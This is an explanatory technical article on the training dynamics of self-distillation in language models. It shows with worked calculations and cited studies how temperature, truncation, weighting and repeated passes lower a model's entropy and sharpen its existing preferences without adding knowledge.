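# Why fine-tuning a language model on its own outputs sharpens its existing preferences rather than adding knowledge

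## What it means to train a model on its own answers

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then adjust it in smaller rounds of further training, called fine-tuning. The examples for fine-tuning can come from people, from a stronger model, or from the model itself. In the last case, the model answers a set of questions and is then trained on its answers. This costs little because nobody has to write or buy solutions. Researchers have reported both better test scores and damage from this practice. Any explanation of these results has to start from the fact that the answers are samples from a probability distribution the model already has.

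### How a model produces an answer

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. When researchers speak of a model's "preferences", they may mean only that it assigns some answers higher probabilities than others.

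Sampling means drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. Two settings, temperature and top-p, change these probabilities. As an example, say three tokens could come next, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, T = 0.5 makes them about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and T = 2 makes them about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The tokens keep the same ranking at each of these temperatures. Top-p truncation keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8 and T = 1, the first two tokens remain, with probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling, and the third can't be drawn.

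Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p truncation, under the name nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Plain sampling from GPT-2, an OpenAI model of that year, drifted into gibberish because tens of thousands of bad tokens, each unlikely, together had a real chance of being drawn. Searching for highly probable text instead produced repetitive loops. Truncation largely avoided both problems. But a sample drawn with truncation, or at any temperature other than 1, comes from an altered version of the model's distribution, which matters when the sample is used as training data.

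Fine-tuning takes a question and a target answer and computes the cross-entropy loss, the sum of −ln p over the target's tokens. The loss is 0.92 for a target with probability 0.4 and 0.22 for one with probability 0.8. A gradient step then changes the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The target gains probability and, since probabilities sum to one, other answers lose some. The loss doesn't depend on whether the target is correct, so a wrong target gains probability in the same way as a right one.

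### Measures of spread, confidence and success

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is calculated as −Σ p ln p, and using the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. The distribution 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90 nats, and lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 reduces this to 0.59. Three equally likely tokens would have an entropy of 1.10, and a distribution with all its probability on one token has an entropy of zero. Entropy can be low whether the answer is right or wrong.

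Whether a model's confidence can be trusted is a separate question with two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence, eight should be right, and if only six are, the model is overconfident. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. If two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer has higher confidence in three of the four correct-incorrect pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.75.

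If the same four confidences rise to 0.99, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, their order stays the same, so discrimination is still 0.75. But average confidence rises from 0.63 to 0.91, while half the answers are still wrong. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measure the two properties separately because a single calibration score would mix a general rise in confidence with a loss of ranking.

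The last two measures are pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) estimates pass@k by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones and computing 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. If two of five samples are correct, the estimate is 0.4 for pass@1 and 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 for pass@2.

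A model can solve far more problems with many samples than with one. Codex, the OpenAI code model in that work, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The best temperature also depended on the number of samples. For one of the smaller models, it was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred, since extra samples help only if they differ.

### Three kinds of self-generated training data

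*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes a question that shows how the sources of training data differ. A family orders one appetiser for 10 dollars and four main courses for 20 dollars each, then adds a 20% tip on the whole bill. How much does the family spend? Three solutions sampled from the model give totals of 108, 96 and 108 dollars. The first and third are correct, and the second leaves out the appetiser.

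Raw self-training uses all three solutions, including the mistake. On average, the training set then contains answers in the same proportions as the model produces them, and if the samples exactly follow the model's distribution, the gradient steps cancel out on average. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, but with altered sampling settings. They took one solution for each of about 10,000 programming problems, ran none of the code, and removed only empty responses and one-line stubs.

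Self-selected training uses the model's own votes, likelihoods or confidence to choose which outputs to reinforce. A majority vote would keep the two solutions that end in 108. Votes can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of high-scoring outputs; *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes this method. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), the model is instead prompted to check its candidate solutions, and only those that pass become training data. This is also self-selection, because the same model writes and checks the solutions, and it can accept wrong ones.

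An outside check is a signal about correctness that does not come from the model, such as a reference answer, a test suite or a proof checker. It need not involve a person at the moment of checking. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, stress that a compiler's verdict is independent of the model's internal state. In the restaurant example an answer key would keep exactly the solutions that the vote kept. The two methods part only where the majority is wrong, as in an imagined second draw:

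| Training data | Samples 108, 96, 108 | Samples 96, 108, 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | all three | all three |
| Self-selected, by vote | both 108s | both 96s |
| Outside check, by answer key | both 108s | the single 108 |

An answer key covers only the final number, so a solution that reached 108 through bad reasoning would pass.

### What counts as new knowledge

New knowledge here means answers or facts that the starting model could not produce even with many samples or much computation. A change in how often the model gives an answer it could already produce may be useful, but it is not new knowledge.

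On one of the problems that Chen and colleagues print, a single sample from Codex passed the tests with probability 0.005. Training that raised this to 0.5 would multiply pass@1 on that problem by a hundred, and a user who sees one answer at a time would notice a large improvement. But the original model could already produce a working program, since a thousand independent samples from it would have included at least one with a probability above 99%.

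Sharpening is a specific kind of change in how often a model gives each answer. It moves probability towards answers the model already rates highly, so a solution with a probability of 0.005 would normally become less likely. He et al. draw the same contrast, describing rewards derived from the model itself as amplifying existing preferences rather than adding new knowledge.

The boundary is open to dispute, partly because "many samples" has no natural limit. The formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities never gives any token exactly zero, so every finite text has some chance of appearing. On a strict reading, no training could add an answer, so a usable definition has to limit the number of samples. Even with a limit, a model can succeed by guessing. On a four-option question, random choice picks the right option at least once in eight tries about 90% of the time, and nobody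 would call that knowledge. A correct answer among many samples is better evidence of knowledge when the task is to write a program or proof, because those are hard to get right by luck.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count answers that are present but hard to find as knowledge the model already has. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model cannot create information it lacks by training on itself, but argue that it could gain from "hidden knowledge" that takes a lot of computation to extract. Scoring a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The definition above includes such answers in what the model already has, because it allows for a lot of computation. Someone who cares mainly about ordinary use could reasonably exclude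 them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe capability in code models that fixed sampling settings leave unused.

### From pseudo-labels to language models

Self-training is much older than language models. *Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), counts it among the earliest methods of semi-supervised learning, where a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The classifier first trains on the labelled examples. It then assigns labels, called pseudo-labels, to the unlabelled examples on which it is most confident, and a new classifier trains on both sets. The selection is essential because, according to the survey, the new classifier would perform identically to the first if the first labelled everything at once.

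*Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) explains that under ordinary maximum-likelihood training, unlabelled examples carry no information about the labels. They become useful only with an added assumption. The paper assumes that the classes are well separated, and its method expresses this as a penalty on the entropy of predictions for unlabelled examples. Self-training is a special case of this method. On artificial data that met the assumption, the penalty lowered the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier that had all the labels. When the researchers redrew the classes so that they cut across the clusters in the data, tuning set the penalty close to zero and the benefit disappeared. The improvement depended on a true assumption about the data, which the classifier's own predictions could not supply.

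*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied the idea to deep neural networks by treating the class the network rated most probable as the true label. With 600 labelled images of handwritten digits, test error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%, and the entropy of predictions on unlabelled images fell from 0.0349 to 0.0067. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) uses the term "self-sharpening" for methods in which a single model labels its own data in this way.

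These classifiers always kept some true labels in the training set. In 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues trained a model on its own answers without true labels, although their prompts contained a few worked examples written by people. They had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write 32 solutions to each training question, kept those that reached the most frequent answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. An earlier method by Zelikman and colleagues had also trained a model on its own reasoning, but it used the true answers as hints.

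On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, training raised accuracy from 74.4% to 82.1% when the answer was chosen by a vote over many solutions, and from 56.5% to 73.5% with a single solution. The single-solution result was close to what voting had reached before training, so much of that gain matched what the model could already achieve before this training by sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer. People had supplied the training questions. When the model wrote its own, starting from ten real ones, single-solution accuracy reached only 66.2%. The best temperature for voting also rose, from 0.7 before training to 1.2 after it, which the researchers believed was because training had reduced the entropy of the model's outputs.

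## What one gradient step does to the model's certainty

When a model is trained on exact samples of its own answers, the gradient steps cancel on average, so the average step does not make it more certain. Each step raises the probability of the answer it trains on. Likely answers are sampled often but gain only a little each time, while rare answers gain much more when they are sampled, so the frequent small gains balance the rare large ones.

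### Why the average step is zero

Take one question, and let p(y) be the probability the model gives to answer y. The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the network's parameters changes. Fine-tuning lowers the loss −ln p(y), so a step on answer y moves the parameters in the direction ∇ ln p(y). The average over the model's own answers works out as follows:

1. Weighting each direction by the chance of drawing that answer gives Σ p(y) ∇ ln p(y).
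2. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇p(y) / p(y), so the sum equals Σ p(y) × ∇p(y) / p(y).
3. The factor p(y) cancels, which leaves Σ ∇p(y).
4. A sum of gradients is the gradient of the sum, so this equals ∇ Σ p(y).
5. The probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

Statisticians call ∇ ln p the score, and it is a textbook result that its average is zero. This result does not depend on the network's design or on which answers are correct, but it requires answers sampled exactly from the current model, at temperature 1 and without truncation.

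The average of −ln p(y) over the model's own answers is, by definition, its entropy. Lowering this loss by fine-tuning need not lower the entropy, however, because fine-tuning treats the sampled answers as fixed data. A change in the parameters affects the entropy by changing both the loss on each answer and how often the model would draw that answer. Fine-tuning follows only the change in loss, which averages to zero by the identity above. The whole gradient of the entropy therefore comes from the change in frequencies, which fine-tuning leaves out.

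The identity describes only the average gradient at the current parameters, so training can still change the model's entropy. A real batch contains a limited number of answers, so its gradient is rarely exactly zero. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each gradient using recent ones, and the rescaled steps need not average to zero. Entropy is also a curved function of the parameters, so steps that cancel on average can still change the average entropy.

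After the first step, the model has changed, but the remaining samples still come from its earlier version. If it has not yet trained on those samples, the average step moves it back towards where it started. Suppose an answer had probability 0.70 when the model wrote the samples and has 0.76 now. The answer makes up 70% of the samples on average, so the average step lowers its probability. If the model instead draws new answers after every step, the average step is zero at each new position, and nothing pulls the model back. This argument fails if the model trains on the same answers twice, because it has already moved towards those particular answers.

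Sumit and colleagues tested the prediction that exact samples cause no steady drift. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions with one exact sample each, trained it for one pass on those answers, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. The entropy of its answers was 0.292 nats per token in the first round and 0.296 in the fifth. In their standard version, which used truncated samples and two passes over each answer, entropy fell steadily. The result with exact samples fits the identity, but it is limited evidence because they ran that version with only one random seed.

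### What a single sampled answer does

Networks compute probabilities from scores called logits. The probability of answer k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^z over all answers, so only the differences between logits matter. To keep the calculation simple, suppose each whole answer has its own logit and a gradient step changes the logits directly. A real network produces logits token by token from shared parameters, a complication covered below.

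The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e_y, as Ren and Sutherland derive in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). Here p is the list of probabilities and e_y is a list with a one for the sampled answer and zeros elsewhere. A step of size η therefore changes the logits from z to

z + η(e_y − p)

The sampled answer's logit rises by η(1 − p_y), and every other logit k falls by ηp_k. The sampled answer always gains probability, because its logit rises while all the others fall. An answer with probability 0.95 gains only 0.05η in its logit when the model draws it, and an answer with probability 0.05 gains 0.95η. On average, the change in logit k is

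p_k × η(1 − p_k) − (1 − p_k) × ηp_k = 0

This is the zero-average identity again, now for the logits.

Suppose a model has two possible answers, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the step size is 0.5, which is large enough to make the changes easy to see. The gap between the two logits starts at ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If the model draws the first answer, a gradient step raises its logit by 0.15 and lowers the other by 0.15, so the gap widens by 0.30. If it draws the second answer, the gap narrows by 0.70.

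| Answer drawn | Chance of the draw | Change in logit gap | New probability of first answer | New entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | +0.30 | 0.759 | 0.552 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.70 | 0.537 | 0.690 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.692 | 0.594 |

The entropy was 0.611 before the step, so it falls by 0.017 on average, even though the average change in the logit gap is exactly zero.

The first answer's average probability also falls slightly, from 0.700 to 0.692. The step therefore makes this model more certain on average without moving probability towards its most likely answer, so it does not count as sharpening in the sense used here. The average entropy falls because the draw is random. The model ends up at either 0.76 or 0.54, and the average entropy of those two outcomes is lower than the entropy at 0.70.

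### When sampling noise lowers or raises entropy

The direction of this effect depends on how entropy curves as the logit gap changes. Call the gap d and the first answer's probability p. For two answers, the entropy is

H = ln(1 + e^d) − dp

Its slope with respect to d is −dp(1 − p), and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is

p(1 − p) × [d(2p − 1) − 1]

Drawing the first answer adds 2η(1 − p) to the gap and drawing the second subtracts 2ηp. The average change is zero, so the slope contributes nothing to the average entropy. The average squared change is 4η²p(1 − p). Multiplying half the curvature by this figure gives the average change in entropy for small steps:

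2η²p²(1 − p)² × [d(2p − 1) − 1]

For p = 0.7 and η = 0.5, the formula gives −0.015, while the exact value is −0.017. The difference comes from higher-order terms, which matter at such a large step size.

The sign depends only on the bracket. When the two answers are equally likely, d is zero and the bracket is −1. Entropy is at its maximum there, so any movement lowers it. As the first answer becomes more likely, the bracket rises, reaching zero when p is about 0.82. Beyond that point, sampling noise raises the average entropy. At p = 0.9 with η = 0.5, the average entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.327. Drawing the favourite barely changes the model, but the occasional draw of the other answer lowers the favourite's probability to 0.79 and raises entropy a lot. With a step this large, the sign changes slightly above 0.82, between 0.85 and 0.90.

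These figures come from a calculation on a two-answer model, and the threshold of 0.82 may not apply to a language model with tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position. But the example shows that noise from a single step does not always make a model more certain.

The noise effect is also small in ordinary conditions. It is proportional to η², so halving the step size cuts it to a quarter. Averaging the gradient over several independent answers to the question reduces it in proportion to the number of answers. It is soon outweighed by effects proportional to η, which appear as soon as training treats some answers differently from others.

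### Steps that weight some answers more than others

Selection and reinforcement learning both give answers different weights. Keeping some answers and discarding the rest amounts to weights of one and zero, and a reward can act as a weight directly. If answer y has weight w_y, drawing it changes the logits by ηw_y(e_y − p). When the model draws answer k, logit k rises by ηw_k(1 − p_k), and when it draws any other answer y, logit k falls by ηw_y p_k. Adding these up with their probabilities gives the average change in logit k:

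ηp_k(w_k − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average weight of the model's answers. Raw self-training weights all answers equally, so w_k − w̄ is zero and, as before, nothing changes on average. Adding the same constant to every weight also changes nothing on average, because only differences between weights have a systematic effect. Answers with above-average weights tend to gain.

The effect on entropy follows from how entropy depends on each logit. A small increase in logit k changes the entropy at a rate of −p_k(ln p_k + H). Since the average of ln p_k is −H, adding up the changes over all the logits gives a covariance:

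change in entropy ≈ −Cov(ln p_k, change in logit k)

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when the logits of likely answers rise relative to those of unlikely ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, insert the average logit change for the basic reinforcement learning update and obtain

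change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(ln p_k, p_k(w_k − w̄))

In reinforcement learning, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward. Training on an answer with a high advantage makes the model's distribution more peaked (lower entropy) if the answer was already likely, and flatter (higher entropy) if it was rare. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the same effect for rewards of one and zero.

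In the two-answer model, a majority vote would give the first answer a weight of one and the second a weight of zero. An answer key would reverse these weights if the second answer were correct. The table shows the result of the average step, again with η = 0.5. Its last row uses log-probabilities as weights, a case discussed below.

| Weights | Probability of first answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
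| Before the step | 0.700 | 0.611 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.611 |
| One for the first answer, zero for the second | 0.742 | 0.571 |
| Zero for the first answer, one for the second | 0.654 | 0.645 |
| Log-probability of each answer | 0.736 | 0.577 |

For a weight on the first answer alone, the covariance formula predicts a fall in entropy of 0.037 nats, close to the 0.040 in the table. Unlike the noise effect, this fall is proportional to η, and averaging over more samples doesn't shrink it. A weight on the second answer raises entropy, so an outside check can make a model less certain when its most likely answer is wrong.

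Cui and colleagues measured both sides of their formula while training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, large early in training and then levelling off. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was higher on easy questions, where the model's likely answers tend to be right, and lower on hard ones.

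Cui and colleagues based their rewards on outside checks of answers to mathematics and programming problems, so falling entropy alone can't show that a model has been training on its own judgement. Across runs with 11 models, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. They suggest that likely answers were often correct early in training, so rewarding correct answers also rewarded likely ones. They could predict accuracy from entropy with a simple exponential curve, though they caution that other studies, with different models or data, saw different patterns.

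A small number of tokens contributed most of the effect. At the first training step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. When the researchers restricted the updates on a small share of high-covariance tokens, entropy no longer collapsed and the models did better on mathematics. This is stronger evidence than the matching curves because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect change.

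Even random weights can change entropy if the training algorithm treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. Many reinforcement learning methods take several steps on the same batch and use clipping, which stops updates from pushing a token's probability too far from its value when the model wrote the answer. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. The upper limit therefore holds back rare tokens but not very likely ones. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that under random rewards and some further conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit, which restricts how far a token's probability can fall, raises it. Clipping has no effect on the first step on a batch, because no probability has moved yet.

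### Weighting by log-probability

Suppose the weight of an answer is the log-probability the model itself gives it. Such a weight is a self-reward, a score that uses no information from outside the model. The average weight is then −H, and the average change in logit k is

ηp_k(ln p_k + H)

Answers whose log-probability is above average gain, and the others lose. Putting this into the formula for entropy gives

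change in entropy ≈ −η Σ p_k²(ln p_k + H)²

Every term in the sum is a square, so to first order the entropy cannot rise. It stays the same only if all the possible answers are equally likely, because the model then has no preference to strengthen. This result has no threshold like the 0.82 in the noise calculation. In the two-answer example, one average step raises the favourite's probability from 0.700 to 0.736 and lowers the entropy from 0.611 to 0.577 nats.

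The result also holds in a real network, however its parameters produce the answers. The average direction of this weighted step, Σ p(y) ln p(y) ∇ ln p(y), is the negative gradient of the entropy, a term that ordinary fine-tuning leaves out. A small step of this kind on one question is therefore a step of direct entropy minimisation on that question.

Each step weights the sampled answer's gradient by its log-probability, which is never positive, so the step lowers that answer's probability or leaves it unchanged. Unlikely answers have more negative weights, so their steps push them down harder. Likely answers gain probability on average because the others lose more.

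Repeated steps would keep concentrating probability, so training methods often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that when the reward is the starting model's log-probability and the penalty is suitable, the best possible result is to raise the starting probability of every whole answer to a power above one and rescale. With a power of two, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.84 and 0.16, regardless of which answer is correct.

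### How a step on one answer changes others

In a real network, answers don't have separate logits. The same parameters produce every answer to every question, so a step on one example also changes the model's output on others. Ren and Sutherland break this influence down into three factors. After a step on question x with target answer y, the change in the model's log-probabilities on another question x′ is approximately

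−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

G is the gradient p − e_y from the single-draw calculation, which gives the direction and strength of the update. K measures how similarly the logits for the two questions depend on the parameters. It is large when the same parameter changes affect both sets of logits, and close to zero when changes that affect one set barely affect the other. A converts logit changes into log-probability changes by subtracting their average, so that the probabilities still add up to one. The formula ignores terms of order η² and higher.

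An answer contains many tokens, so the full formula adds up the influence of each one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this complexity by applying the formula only to the first token of an answer.

By the zero-average identity, G averages to zero when the model draws its answers exactly, so the first-order influence on every other question also averages to zero. In practice the match is less exact. In the run by Sumit and colleagues where the entropy of generated answers stayed flat, the model began calibrated, but its confidence on separate multiple-choice questions still fell by 0.073 relative to its accuracy. With only one seed, we can't tell whether noise, the optimiser or higher-order effects caused the drop.

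Under unequal weights, the average influence is no longer zero, and a preference that training strengthens on one question can spread to similar ones. This doesn't always make the model more certain on those questions. Suppose a second question has the same two answer options, and K passes on a fifth of the logit change. A vote for the first option widens the logit gap by 0.21 on the original question and shifts it by 0.042 toward that option on the second. If the model gave the first option a probability of 0.40 on the second question, it now gives about 0.41, so its entropy there rises slightly.

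Ren and Sutherland first demonstrated this influence on handwritten digits. Training a network on an image of a 4 also raised the probability it gave to "4" for images of similar-looking 9s. They then fine-tuned language models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses. The responses came from existing datasets rather than the models themselves, but the formula applies to any target.

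The researchers tracked the probabilities the models assigned to responses during training, including responses outside the training data. The probability of the training responses rose steadily. Rephrased versions, which the models never trained on, became more probable at first and then less probable. The researchers explain this by a change in the balance of two effects. Early on, G is large, and training also raises the probability of similar responses. As the model learns its targets, G shrinks. The requirement that probabilities add up to one then has the larger effect, and other responses become less probable. Versions with the words in random order became less probable from the start because they had too little in common with the targets to benefit from the first effect.

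Fine-tuning also raised the probability of answering a question with the response to a different training question. Ren and Sutherland propose this as one cause of hallucination after fine-tuning, since a model may answer one question with material it learned for another. The change makes an existing response more likely but adds no fact about the question being asked.

Ren and Sutherland also examined negative steps, which lower an answer's probability. Reinforcement learning takes such steps whenever it gives an answer a negative weight. A negative step reverses the single-draw formula, so the answer's logit falls and every other logit k rises by ηp_k, with the most likely alternative rising most. For example, if three answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, pushing down the third with η = 0.5 changes them to about 0.66, 0.29 and 0.05. The second answer loses probability even though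 its logit rises, because the first answer's logit rises more. They call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when training pushes down an answer that was already unlikely.

Experiments with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, showed this squeezing of probability into the likeliest continuations. The log-probability of those continuations rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while almost all the other tracked responses became less likely. The squeezing was weaker when the model was first trained on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely.

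Those responses came from a fixed dataset. When a model draws its own answers, it seldom produces very unlikely ones, so training seldom pushes them down. Centring the rewards gives below-average answers negative weights but does not change the average step, ηp_k(w_k − w̄). So, to first order, negative steps on exact samples cause no entropy loss beyond what the covariance formula already includes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the three-factor analysis to reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, where the effective step size differs from token to token. *SPS* (2026) gives squeezing a larger role in this setting, arguing that it is an underlying cause of entropy collapse because it keeps moving probability to tokens that already dominate.

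## How sampling settings, repeated passes and small samples cause sharpening

Training once on exact samples has no systematic effect because the samples follow the model's own distribution, p. In practice, developers often sample with temperature or truncation settings that produce a different distribution, q. The average change in logit k is then

η(q_k − p_k)

Training shifts probability toward answers that are more common in q than in p, and the average step is zero only when the model matches q. On average, this is the same as training on exact samples from p with answer k weighted by q_k / p_k, even though nobody has judged or selected any answers.

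Training several times on the same answers, or on very few answers, can also make a model more certain, because it learns the chance features of that particular sample.

### Temperature

If p_k is the model's probability of giving answer k, sampling at temperature T changes that probability to q_k, which is proportional to p_k^(1/T). The weight q_k / p_k is then proportional to p_k^(1/T − 1). When T is below 1, this weight increases with p_k, so the most likely answers receive the largest weights.

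Suppose a model chooses among three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the developer samples at temperature T = 0.8. Sampling at this temperature raises each probability to the power 1/0.8 = 1.25 and renormalizes, which gives 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. With learning rate η, the first fine-tuning step on these samples raises the first option's logit by 0.042η on average and lowers the other two by 0.014η and 0.028η.

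If training fits these samples perfectly, the model's new distribution is p^(1/T), rescaled to sum to one. Sampling from the new model at the same temperature applies the exponent again, so n rounds give p^(1/T^n), also rescaled. Zhang and colleagues state the general rule that successive temperatures multiply. Five rounds at temperature 0.8 are therefore equivalent to one round at 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

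| Rounds at T = 0.8 | Equivalent single temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.54, 0.29, 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.65, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.79, 0.17, 0.05 | 0.63 |

The ranking never changes, and correctness plays no part. If the second answer is the right one, its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.17.

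A temperature above 1 has the opposite effect. Five rounds at T = 1.25 flatten the same distribution to about 0.39, 0.33 and 0.29, with an entropy of 1.09 nats, just below the maximum of 1.10. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, one round at T = 0.8 and one at T = 1.25 would return the model to its original distribution.

These figures are for a perfect fit. If training stops early, the model moves only part of the way toward them. They also describe a single choice, such as the next token. A long answer involves many choices, and applying the temperature to each token in turn is not the same as raising the whole answer's probability to a power.

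Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the temperature used to sample training data and the temperature used at test time multiply in a real model. They fine-tuned copies of a 30-billion-parameter model on code sampled at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0, without truncation, and tested each copy at several temperatures. A curve based only on the product of the two temperatures explained 75% of the variation in test scores.

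In these calculations, the target stays fixed during each round, so the model can reach it. If the developer recomputes the target from the current model at every step, the target keeps moving ahead of the model. In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models this way to restore variety after reinforcement learning had made them nearly deterministic. The target at each token was the model's own full distribution at T = 1.2, so the target itself contained no sampling noise.

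In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, entropy rose from below 0.08 nats per token to above 0.12 within 15 steps, while accuracy on mathematics and science questions stayed about the same. In a longer run, entropy rose faster after about step 16 and reached roughly 2.5 nats by step 31. The same procedure raised entropy from about 0.8 nats to more than 7 in 17 steps in a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. A uniform choice among about 1,100 tokens has an entropy of 7 nats.

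Yang and colleagues also ran the procedure at T = 0.8 on a model whose entropy they had raised, and its entropy fell again. They show that, with the loss function used in that run, each step follows the gradient of the entropy multiplied by 1 − 1/T. This factor is positive above T = 1 and negative below it, so training at a low temperature directly minimises entropy, as using log-probabilities as weights did.

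Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, studied the long-run effect of repeatedly adding a model's own samples to its training data. At sampling temperatures below 1, nearly every starting distribution ends with almost all its probability on one output. At temperatures above 1, some outputs may disappear, and the rest become equally likely. Each new sample is a smaller share of the growing dataset, but the shifts accumulate because they keep going in the same direction. The theorems apply however close the temperature is to 1, provided the model can fit its data accurately.

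### Top-p truncation

Top-p truncation sets the target probability of every dropped token to zero. Unlike a change of temperature, it doesn't alter the odds between the tokens it keeps. With p = 0.95, a token with a probability of at least 0.95 meets the threshold alone, so the sampler picks it every time, as in greedy sampling.

The next table follows a choice between four tokens, again assuming a perfect fit after each round.

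| Round | Probabilities | Tokens kept at the next sampling | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900, 0.045, 0.035, 0.020 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.918, 0.046, 0.036, 0 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.952, 0.048, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sampler could draw the second most likely token in the first two rounds. By the third, removing the other tokens had raised the most likely token's probability above 0.95, so the sampler could no longer draw the second token either.

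Repeated truncation can make a nearly certain token completely certain, but it may leave a choice among a few likely tokens unchanged. For example, the distribution 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 never changes, because it takes all three tokens to reach 0.95. In general, truncation stops changing a distribution once every remaining token has a probability above 0.05, which leaves at most 19 tokens.

Sumit and colleagues measured this effect in their small Qwen3 model, which they trained with top-p 0.95. The share of sampling steps that were greedy rose from 73% to 90% over five rounds. The truncated distribution kept 81% of the model's entropy at the start and 64% at the end, so truncation removed a larger share of the remaining entropy as the model became more certain.

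In real training, a token dropped by truncation loses probability gradually rather than all at once in one round. Zhang and colleagues show that a gradient step lowers the token's logit by ηp, where η is the learning rate and p is the token's current probability. The step shrinks as the token becomes rarer but never reaches zero, so the token keeps losing probability as long as training continues on the truncated samples.

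vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, applies temperature before truncation, so temperature can also change which tokens are removed. In the four-token example, sampling at T = 0.8 raises the most likely token's probability from 0.900 to 0.953, and after truncation the sampler picks that token every time from the first round. At T = 2, its probability falls to 0.64 and truncation keeps all four tokens. Combining a high temperature with a strict limit on the number of candidate tokens makes the probabilities of the remaining tokens more equal and removes the others. Zhang and colleagues used this combination to train models on their own code.

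### Fitting the same answer more than once

Developers often train on the same answers for two or more passes. The first pass makes the model more likely to give those answers, so by the second pass they are no longer fresh samples from the model. Training on a fresh sample might undo some of the change, because the sample could be a different answer, but a second pass over the same answer can't.

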